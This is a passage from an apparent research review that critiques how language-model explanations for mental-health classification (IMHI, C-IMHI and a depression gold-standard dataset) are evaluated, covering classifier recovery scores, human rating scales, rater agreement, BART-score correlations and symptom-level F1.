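Removing one concept at a time can also hide a real cause. If either the short nights or the loss of interest would be enough for "Yes", removing just one changes little, and both look unimportant. Mayne and colleagues criticise single edits for similar reasons, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. The researcher should therefore also remove both symptoms together. If "Yes" answers then fell from 45 to 15, the explanations would be correct that the symptoms mattered, but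 still incomplete without the sertraline.

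## Is the explanation true of the post and clinically sound?

An explanation can report a model's real reasons and still misdescribe the post, because the model may have misread it. An explanation-only classifier can't detect such a mistake, since it never receives the post, and sometimes it rewards one. Here are two explanations of the invented post about the rent, both for the label "Yes" in stress detection, with illustrative probabilities:

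| Explanation | True of the post? | Classifier's probability for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "The poster is awake at three, doing sums." | Yes | 0.45 |
| "The poster is awake at three, doing sums, and has panic attacks." | No | 0.97 |

The classifier outputs "No" for the first explanation, which is true but vague. It outputs "Yes" for the second, which counts as correct even though the explanation contains an invented symptom. If 10 explanations in 100 were as vague as the first and the classifier got the rest right, the recovery score would be 90%. Adding an invented panic attack to each of those 10 would make them false but raise the score to 100%.

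The score also doesn't depend on which post an explanation belongs to. Suppose someone shuffled the explanations in a test set among posts with the same label, so that the post about the rent could end up with an explanation about a divorce. The score would stay the same, because the classifier would still receive the same explanations with the same labels.

### Published examples

Real explanations contain errors like these. In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Ji and colleagues, largely the same team that later built IMHI, asked ChatGPT whether the writer of a Dreaddit post was likely to suffer from very severe stress. The writer quotes an account of a woman who can't leave her unfaithful boyfriend because he would block her and delete her number. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and attributed the woman's attachment and fear of being blocked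 to the writer, so its explanation supports the label but misdescribes the post.

MentalGLM made a subtler error with Zhai and colleagues' example, the post about loved ones leaving. According to its explanation, the writer expects to "grow old and die alone". The writer expects to be left and mentions dying, but says nothing about old age. The addition makes the explanation fit the label "fortune teller error" better, because it is one more bleak prediction. GPT-4's explanation is also inaccurate, because it says the writer concludes that everyone will go away, although the post makes exceptions for both parents.

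### The rating scheme for IMHI

Human judges can catch such errors if they compare the explanation with the post. The raters who scored 200 of ChatGPT's explanations for Yang and colleagues used four scales. Three of these scales have the following criteria:

| Score | Consistency | Reliability | Professionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not fit the label | Invented content, such as a symptom the writer doesn't have | No supporting evidence, or omits a highly critical symptom |
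| 1 | Fits the label, but reads poorly and has several errors | Right facts, wrong reasoning | A little evidence, but omits more critical symptoms |
| 2 | Fits the label, with a few minor errors | Mostly right, with non-critical misinformation or faulty reasoning | Several pieces of evidence, but omits less critical symptoms |
| 3 | Fits the label, fluent and free of errors | Completely reliable | All the relevant evidence in the post |

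The reliability scale refers to the post, but the general instructions name an expert's explanation as the correct reference. A rater who relied mainly on the expert's text might penalise a true detail that the expert left out.

Despite its name, professionality mostly measures completeness. Raters compare the explanation with a list of depression symptoms. Two psychology doctoral students drew up the list from a standard questionnaire (the PHQ-9) and ranked the symptoms by how critical they are, with suicidal thoughts first and poor sleep much further down. An explanation could mention every symptom on the list and still draw a poor conclusion from them. The list also covers only depression, while IMHI includes loneliness, wellness and causes of stress. For an explanation of the label "work", raters would have to decide for themselves what counts as good evidence.

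The fourth scale, overall quality, is based on the other three. An explanation gets 0 overall if its consistency or reliability is 1 or lower, so fluency or thoroughness can't make up for an invented symptom. This suits a field where a false symptom could mislead a clinician. However, an explanation that scores 2 for consistency, 3 for reliability and 2 for professionality fits none of the overall grades, while one that scores 3, 3 and 1 fits two.

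Most of the 200 explanations averaged above 2.5 for consistency and above 2.0 for reliability. Yang and colleagues also had 200 explanations from MentaLLaMA-chat-13B rated in the same way, and these averaged above 2.2 on all four scales. Their consistency and reliability were comparable to ChatGPT's, but their professionality was much lower, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. They don't report how often the raters agreed. They also don't report how many explanations scored 0 for reliability, which would be the most direct estimate of how often ChatGPT invented symptoms.

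### The ratings for C-IMHI

Zhai and colleagues had two doctoral students in psychology rate 100 explanations by GPT-4, which had received the labels, and 100 by MentalGLM-chat, which chose its own labels. The table shows the average ratings out of 3.

| Scale | GPT-4 | MentalGLM-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2.53 | 2.73 |
| Reliability | 2.30 | 2.57 |
| Professionality | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| Overall | 2.28 | 2.41 |

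The explanation-only classifiers scored between 98 and 100 on GPT-4's test explanations. Yet the median reliability rating for GPT-4 was 2, so at least half of the rated explanations scored 2 or lower. Under the rating scheme, these contained some misinformation or faulty reasoning, even if most of it was not critical. Experts corrected the errors they found, but the 100 rated explanations make up about 1% of the dataset.

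The overall score is more lenient in the Chinese scheme than in IMHI because it is a plain average of the other three scores. An explanation with an invented symptom could score 3 for consistency, 0 for reliability and 3 for professionality, which would give it an overall score of 2.0 in the Chinese scheme and 0 in IMHI. Zhai and colleagues also define professionality differently, by whether the explanation analyses emotions and behaviour correctly, following cognitive behavioural therapy. This is closer to clinical soundness than counting symptoms, and both models scored lowest on it.

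Zhai and colleagues conclude that MentalGLM-chat explains better than GPT-4 overall, but the two samples contain different explanations and the differences in their ratings are small. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the difference of 0.11 in professionality is no larger than its standard error.

MentalGLM-chat's high reliability is also surprising given its labeling mistakes. Half of its 100 explanations came from the CP dataset, where only about 48% of the narrow labels it assigns are correct. Unless the sample was unusually easy, many of these explanations must have argued for at least one wrong label. Raters may have found the reasons credible anyway, or the wrong labels may have been close to the right ones. Separate averages for right and wrong labels would help to settle this.

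Zhai and colleagues report an F1 of about 70% for the two raters' agreement on explanation quality, which they call strong. However, F1 does not correct for agreement by chance. If each rater had randomly scored 60% of the explanations 3, 30% of them 2 and 10% of them 1, they would still have agreed on 46% (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). In that case, if F1 here is simply the share of identical ratings, 70% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.44, which is usually considered moderate.

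Zhai and colleagues also tested their models on 298 sentences written by 50 patients with mood disorders. MentalGLM-chat scored 69.2 on the broad categories and 45.4 on the narrow ones. The test covered only labels, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would satisfy a clinician treating those patients.

### Do the human ratings confirm the recovery scores?

Zhai and colleagues argue that the average consistency rating of 2.53 supports the classifier's result. It gives some support, because widespread contradictions would have lowered the average. But the scale also covers writing quality, so the average could come from 53 explanations that scored 3 and 47 that scored 2, all of which support their labels and differ only in how well they read. The same average could also include some explanations that scored 0.

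High average scores from both the classifier and the raters don't show that they would pick out the same faulty explanations. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues compare the classifier's results with the raters' scores for each explanation. For C-IMHI, such a comparison would reveal little, because a classifier with a recovery score above 98 would probably make only one or two errors in 100 explanations.

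SWMH offers a better test because its classifier may have made as many as about 700 errors. Researchers could mix 100 explanations that it misclassified with 100 that it classified correctly, and ask raters only whether the reasons support the label. If the raters rejected 60 from the first group and 2 from the second, the classifier would be useful for judging whether explanations support their labels. If they rejected about 5 from each, its errors would be little help in finding faulty explanations. In both cases, the researchers would still need to ask separately whether the reasons are true.

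### Explanations of wrong answers

The earlier study by Yang and colleagues shows how much the quality of an explanation can depend on its label. ChatGPT chose its own answers to yes/no questions about depression and stress, then explained them. Three doctoral students rated 163 of the explanations from 0 to 3 for fluency, reliability, completeness and overall quality, using the post as their reference, and a domain expert examined the ratings. ChatGPT's answer was right in 121 of the 163 cases and wrong in 42.

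| Scale | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | average close to 3 | about the same |
| Reliability | average above 2.7, median 3 | more than half below 1 |
| Completeness | average above 2.5 | average below 2 |

The explanations of wrong answers were as fluent as those of correct ones, so a reader could not have identified them by style. A classifier might also have missed them, because an unreliable explanation can still clearly support ChatGPT's answer.

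The posts that ChatGPT misjudged were also longer than those it classified correctly, averaging 335 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 203, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it missed relevant details in them. The correctly classified group included only posts that a weaker model, InstructGPT-3, had also classified correctly, which may have made that group easier. InstructGPT-3's explanations of those 121 posts averaged below 1 for fluency and below 0.5 for completeness, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

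This matters for the wrong labels in IMHI, though the drop may be a different size there because ChatGPT didn't choose those labels. Where ChatGPT accepted a wrong label without objecting, it had to find reasons for something the post didn't show, so it seems likely to have invented or exaggerated symptoms.

Yang and colleagues report that the raters reached agreement on 96.6% of ChatGPT's scores. They count any score that at least two of the three raters gave. With four possible scores, three people rating at random would meet that standard 62.5% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, varies much more:

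| Scale | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Reliability | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Completeness | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The raters almost always agreed on whether an explanation read well, but they agreed much less often on whether it was reliable, particularly when the answer was wrong. So one rater's view is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting an explanation.

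### BART-score and expert judgement

Since ratings are slow and costly, Yang and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute. The best for explanations of right answers was BART-score, which uses the language model BART to estimate how probable one text is given another. For an explanation y of m tokens and a reference text x, the basic formula is

BART-score = (1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

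Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The average score was −4.05 for explanations of right answers and −4.46 for explanations of wrong ones. The next table shows how the scores correlate with the human ratings.

| Scale | Right answers (121) | Wrong answers (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| Reliability | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Overall | 0.43 | −0.04 |

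A correlation of 0.40 means that BART-score accounts for about 16% of the variation in reliability. For wrong answers, it gives no useful indication of reliability. With only 42 explanations, the 95% interval for the wrong-answer correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.20, so a weak positive relationship is possible, but a strong one is very unlikely. Other measures did better on wrong answers. One built on MentalRoBERTa had a correlation of 0.35 with reliability, and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.54 with completeness.

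These results limit what BART-score can show about the explanations in IMHI. Yang and colleagues used it to compare ChatGPT's explanations with expert-written ones, and found that including examples in the prompt improved ChatGPT's explanations. They also used it to rank models on the IMHI benchmark, where many answers are wrong. On CAMS, MentaLLaMA-chat-13B has an F1 of only 45.5, so perhaps half of its explanations support a wrong cause. For these, BART-score may reflect wording more than accuracy. The earlier study also seems to have compared explanations with posts, so the reference text had probably changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the moderate correlations limit their conclusions, which is why they added the human ratings of MentaLLaMA.

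### Comparing explanations with what experts marked

Experts can also annotate the post instead of the explanation. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), mental health professionals marked the passages that indicated depression in 1,017 social media posts and recorded which of twelve symptoms each post showed, an average of 2.4 per post. Researchers can reuse these annotations to score any number of models.

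The framework combines three measures:

Quality = 0.3 × span recall + 0.4 × symptom F1 + 0.3 × (coherence / 5)

Span recall is the share of the marked passages that the explanation mentions, allowing for small changes in wording. Symptom F1 compares the symptoms named in the explanation with the experts' list. GPT-4.1 rates the explanation's coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence | Quality |
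|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.93 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.99 | 0.707 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.94 | 0.671 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.95 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.93 | 0.717 |

These models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better. Their explanations missed about 40% to 55% of the marked passages, and the symptoms they named matched the experts' only moderately. Yet GPT-4.1 gave them almost full marks for coherence, although it had been told to check whether each explanation correctly tied phrases in the post to symptoms. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) similarly reports that LLM judges underestimated the seriousness of invented content in mental health chatbots' replies. Because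 coherence hardly varies, it adds about 0.3 to every model's quality score and barely helps distinguish between them.

Of the three measures, symptom F1 is the most useful for catching invented symptoms. In one post, someone who once functioned well now barely functions, goes without eating and feels not meant for this world. The experts recorded five symptoms: changes in appetite, worthlessness, difficulty concentrating, suicidal thoughts and hopelessness. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 listed four of these, missed the difficulty concentrating, and added fatigue and loss of interest. That makes four true positives, two false positives and one false negative, so F1 is 8 / (8 + 2 + 1), or 0.73. GPT-4.1 inferred the loss of interest from the decline in functioning, although the post never mentions interest or pleasure. A classifier that sees only the explanation would count this extra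 symptom as further evidence for the label "depression".

Span recall, by contrast, does not penalize false additions. An explanation that quoted the whole post and then invented three symptoms would score 1.0. For symptom F1, the program finds symptoms by keyword, so it could count "no sign of fatigue" as fatigue unless it handles negation.

The experts' annotations can also be disputed. Fatigue is a reasonable reading of "can barely function", and another clinician might have marked it. The researchers acknowledge that the annotations are subjective but don't report how often the experts agreed, so it is hard to say how far below a human clinician an F1 of 0.6 is. The posts also came from a collection chosen for signs of distress, so the results provide little evidence about explanations for "No".

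### A proposal for ratings by clinicians

Most of the raters so far have been doctoral students. In *PIFU*, Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang propose a study in which 12 psychologists and psychiatrists would rate 200 explanations and add written comments. They adapt the IMHI scales to run from 1 to 5, but redefine consistency as whether an explanation fits the post rather than the label. The recovery score can't measure this. They plan to use kappa to measure agreement among the clinicians, but have so far published only the design.

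One of their sample explanations shows why clinicians would be valuable. The post is a single general remark that the worst sadness is the kind people teach themselves to hide. The explanation claims this implies a depressed mood "most of the day, nearly every day", a phrase from the diagnostic criteria for depression. The remark contains no information about how often the writer feels sad, or for how long. Quoting the criteria makes the explanation sound professional, but a clinician should reject it because the post doesn't show that the writer meets them.

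The planned scoring needs work before anyone uses it. Priyadarshana and colleagues combine reliability (β) and professionalism (γ) into a plausibility score for the C explanations of each post:

plausibility = (1/C) × (Σβ ⊕ Σγ) / Σ(βγ)

They don't define ⊕. If it means ordinary addition, two explanations with top ratings of 5 on both scales would score 0.2, while two with the lowest ratings of 1 would score 1.0. They also suggest checking the framework against IMHI, which they describe as a set of explanations approved by expert consensus. That description fits only a small part of IMHI, and its expert-written set would be a safer standard.

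### Asking for evidence that a program can find

*PAT* (2026) also checks individual symptoms against users' posts, but its depression detector ranks symptoms instead of writing an explanation. The researchers took 100 depressed users from each of two datasets and checked by hand whether their posts expressed the top-ranked symptoms. Precision fell in both datasets as the researchers included lower-ranked symptoms. If written explanations behave similarly, the last symptoms in a long list should be trusted least.

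A prompt in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes part of this check automatic. It tells an LLM to mark each of nine depression symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and to copy a short passage from the post as evidence for each "present" or "absent". A program can then search the post for the passage. If an LLM claimed that the writer of the post about the rent had lost their appetite, it would have to make up a quotation, and the search would fail. The "unclear" option also matters, because an LLM shouldn't mark a symptom absent just because the post doesn't mention it.

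The search can confirm only that the words are in the post. ChatGPT attributed the fear of being blocked to the wrong person, but this error would pass the search because the writer did quote that fear. Somebody still has to read the passage in context to see whose fear it was.
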